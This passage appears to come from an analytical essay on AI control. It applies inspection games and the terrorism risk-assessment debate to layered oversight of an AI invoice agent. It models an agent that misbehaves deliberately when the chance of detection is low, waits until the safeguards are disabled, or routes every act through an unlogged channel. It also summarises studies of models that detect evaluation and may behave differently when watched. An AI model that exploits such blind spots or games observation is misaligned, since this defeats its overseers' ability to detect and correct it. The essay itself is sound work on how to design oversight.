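10/11 × 1 − 1/11 × 9 = 1/11

to the agent. Waiting is worth the same, because there is a 1/11 chance that the inspection will be gone by the second quarter and the agent can violate safely. With commitment, the agent complies in the first quarter and violates in the second only if the inspection has already taken place. An inspector who always used up the inspection in the first quarter would leave the second one unprotected every time.

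The schedule depends only on how many periods and inspections are left, so the inspector can follow it despite not knowing how many violations it has already missed. Von Stengel obtains this result by assuming that the penalty for each violation is proportional to the gain it would have brought.

### Missing layers and the number of attempts

With all five layers in place, the staff notice 77% of completed acts, far above the 10% threshold below which deliberate misbehavior becomes worthwhile for the agent. Without the monitor they notice 6.7%, and without the log they notice none. Removing either layer therefore gives the agent a reason to misbehave deliberately and also leaves more of that misbehavior unnoticed. Removing the audit lowers the share they notice only to 76%, and removing the sandbox or the permission limits doesn't change it.

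Suppose the agent makes 100 attempts by mistake each year, regardless of which layers are present, and another 100 deliberately if it would gain overall by misbehaving. The fully equipped office has 4.5 unnoticed acts a year, all of them mistakes. Without the log it has 40, which is 8.8 times as many rather than the 4.4 times calculated earlier. Without the monitor it has 37, or 8.2 times as many. If all the misbehavior were deliberate, the fully equipped office would have no unnoticed acts, so the increase from removing the monitor could not be expressed as a finite ratio.

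Blocking attempts can also deter misbehavior, but only if someone reports the blocks, because otherwise the agent loses nothing by trying. Suppose the agent loses 9 for a reported block, the same as for a detected act. Since the two prevention layers stop 800 of 1,000 attempts, an office without a monitor would need to report only about 1% of its blocks to make misbehavior unprofitable.

### The dispute over intelligent adversaries

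Risk analysts argued about the same assumption after the September 11, 2001 attacks, when the US Department of Homeland Security adopted probabilistic risk assessment for terrorism. The basic formula multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and by its consequences. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) questioned whether such a formula could direct money to the right defenses.

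Ezell and colleagues defended the approach in 2010, calling expected consequences "a useful first-order indicator of terrorism risk" (quoted in Brown and Cox, 2011, *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*). They argued that all probabilities depend on what the analyst currently knows, and that probabilities for terrorists are not fundamentally different from those for earthquakes or machines.

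Brown and Cox reply that attackers, unlike earthquakes, can use a risk assessment to decide what to do. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two because they are probably well defended and the bottom two because they would probably fail. The attacks that the experts considered most likely then have no chance of happening. A different attacker might choose whatever the experts rated most likely to succeed, and then a random ranking would predict the attack just as well.

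Secrecy doesn't solve the problem, because the attacker may still know something the defender doesn't. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance. The defender can protect heavily against one plan or lightly against both. A defender using an ordinary analysis would expect plan B and protect heavily against it. But an attacker who can find out beforehand whether B will work will switch to A in the 40% of cases where B would fail. Heavy protection against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while light protection against both saves an expected 576,000.

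Historical data can mislead for the same reason. Brown and Cox describe a hypothetical record of past attacks in which the defender sees only the totals, while the attacker knows who carried out each one.

| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| All, as the defender sees them | 46% of 1,100 | 11% of 1,011 |
| Elite | 50% of 1,000 | 91% of 11 |
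| Ordinary | 5% of 100 | 10% of 1,000 |

Type B attacks succeed more often for both groups. Type A looks more dangerous in the totals only because elite attackers carried out most of the type A attacks. If the defender strengthened its protection against A and the attackers moved to B, each group's success rate would roughly double. An office that pools monitoring results from simple and capable agents could make the same mistake about which acts its monitor handles well.

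In a letter, Ezell objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that nobody had shown that methods based on toy examples would work at full scale. Brown and Cox answered in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. Correlations that the formula leaves out can reverse its rankings.

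Brown and Cox are right about the general claim, but a counterexample doesn't show how often the formula fails in practice. In their example of the two plans, if the attacker's research can change the odds only slightly, the attacker still chooses B, and they agree that the ordinary recommendation is correct. The definition of risk they criticized is also still in use. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Danger Zone*, a review of more than 60 articles and reports, finds that the literature still centers on threat, vulnerability and consequence.

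The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests. Brown and Cox recommend modeling an attacker's decisions. According to SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, Cox favored two-level models in a 2008 paper. In these models, the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each defense before choosing one. The inspection game is a small model of this kind. Ezell's approach could include the attacker's response as another conditional probability, if someone could estimate it.

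### Average and worst-case catch rates

An office following Ezell and colleagues would use average catch rates, weighted by how often it expects each kind of misbehavior. Brown and Cox would have it consider every mix of misbehavior consistent with what it knows, and choose the layers that do best under the worst mix.

Suppose one monitor misses 5% of plain thefts and 35% of slightly inflated payments, while another misses 22% of both. If the two kinds of act are equally common, the first monitor is better because it misses only 20% on average. The second is better once inflated payments exceed about 57% of attempts. In the worst case, every attempt is an inflated payment and the first monitor misses 35%. If the misbehavior is accidental, past records may be a fair guide to the share of inflated payments, but an agent that misbehaves deliberately could change that share once the monitor was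 in place.

The earlier pair of layers with opposite weaknesses is a good choice whether the agent mixes thefts and inflated payments evenly or picks whichever is missed more often. It misses 1.75% of each, so the agent gains nothing by switching between them. The pair in which both layers are weak on inflated payments misses 6.25% of an even mix, but 12.25% if the agent only inflates payments.

Timing can also make an average misleading. Brown and Cox describe an attacker who waits until the chance of success is high enough, and point out that more patient attackers succeed more often but act less often. The earlier calculation, in which a shared cause disables all five layers 10% of the time, gave a risk of 0.141 because it assumed attempts were spread evenly over time. If the agent attempted misbehavior only while the layers were disabled, every attempt would succeed unnoticed, though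 it might make far fewer attempts.

The missing layers also rank differently in the worst case. In the teaching example, 5% of completed acts leave no record. If those acts all go through one unlogged channel and a deliberate agent always uses it, all 200 completed acts per 1,000 attempts go unnoticed even with every layer in place. The table shows the factor by which unnoticed acts increase when each layer is missing. The middle column repeats the example with equal numbers of mistaken and deliberate attempts.

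| Missing layer | Behavior stays fixed | Half of possible attempts are deterrable | Every act uses the unlogged channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | 4.4 | 8.8 | 1.0 |
| Monitoring | 4.1 | 8.2 | 1.0 |
| Sandbox | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Permission limits | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Human audit | 1.06 | 1.06 | 1.0 |

The log and the monitor matter more if they deter the agent, but they are worthless if the agent can always find their blind spot. The factors for the prevention layers stay the same only because the last column assumes that those layers still stop the same share of attempts. A worst case for the sandbox would be an act that it never stops.

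Worst-case planning could lead an office to conclude that no layer is worth buying, because almost every layer has a blind spot and the office would assume that the agent always finds it. Brown and Cox's rule is useful only if the office can exclude some possibilities, for example by showing that the agent has no access to the unlogged channel. For an agent that mostly makes errors, the average is a better guide than the worst case.

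### Whether AI agents respond to oversight

The inspection game applies only if the agent has something to lose. A passenger loses money when an inspector catches him, but the invoice agent's loss of 9 has no obvious equivalent. The office could shut the agent down, restrict its access or have the developer retrain it. These outcomes deter the agent only if the underlying model tends to avoid them, and an operator can't assume that it does.

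The closest evidence concerns evaluation awareness, in which a model picks up on signs that it is being tested. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers have observed it in open-weight and proprietary models, including in reports by Google in 2025 and by Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026. For each of six models, the study trained a simple classifier to tell test prompts from ordinary ones using the model's internal activity. At the best point in each network, the classifier scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

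That result shows that the models' internal activity differs between tests and ordinary use, but not that this difference changes their behavior. According to the study, some existing reports measure what a model represents internally and others measure what it says or does, so nobody can simply combine them into one rate.

Models don't always accept what they are told about their situation. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models told that they were in real use still indicated 15% to 55% of the time that they were being evaluated. Text written in the style of AI researchers raised the rate by 13% to 27%. The study suggests that models may behave differently when they appear to be observed for reasons other than scheming or self-preservation. If so, an agent that changes its behavior under observation may not be weighing the chance of being caught,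 and a better audit might not reduce its attempts to misbehave.

Deterrence depends on the agent's own estimate of its chance of being caught, which complicates the removal calculation. If an office switched off a monitor that the agent knew nothing about, the number of attempts might stay the same. An agent that treated ordinary work as a possible test might behave well even in an office with no monitor, but its good record would then be a poor guide to how an agent without that suspicion would behave.

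*AI Knows When It's Being Watched* (2026) describes a more direct experiment, with 100 sessions under five conditions. Some agents are told that researchers are observing and recording them, and others are told that nobody is. In another condition, agents have an academic audience but are told that no one is monitoring the session, which helps separate the effect of monitoring from the effect of knowing who will read the output. The inspection game depends on how agents respond when the chance of being caught rises from 7% to 10.5%, and even a clear difference between watched and unwatched agents would not show that.

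A long period without incidents under a monitor doesn't show how often an agent would misbehave without one. Brown and Cox cite an evaluation of a US military system for forecasting political crises, in which a crude model based largely on the recent past came close to the target of 80% accuracy. The model would still have missed every new conflict, because it predicted that things would stay as they were. An office that has always had a monitor has a similar problem, because its records don't cover any period without one.

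Until someone measures how the agent responds to losing a layer, an operator can calculate how large the response would have to be to change a decision. If the agent's behavior stays fixed, losing the monitor multiplies the risk by 4.1 and losing the sandbox multiplies it by 2.5. Losing the sandbox would be worse only if it increased attempts at least 1.65 times as much as losing the monitor did. That could happen if the agent rarely tries acts that the sandbox usually stops.
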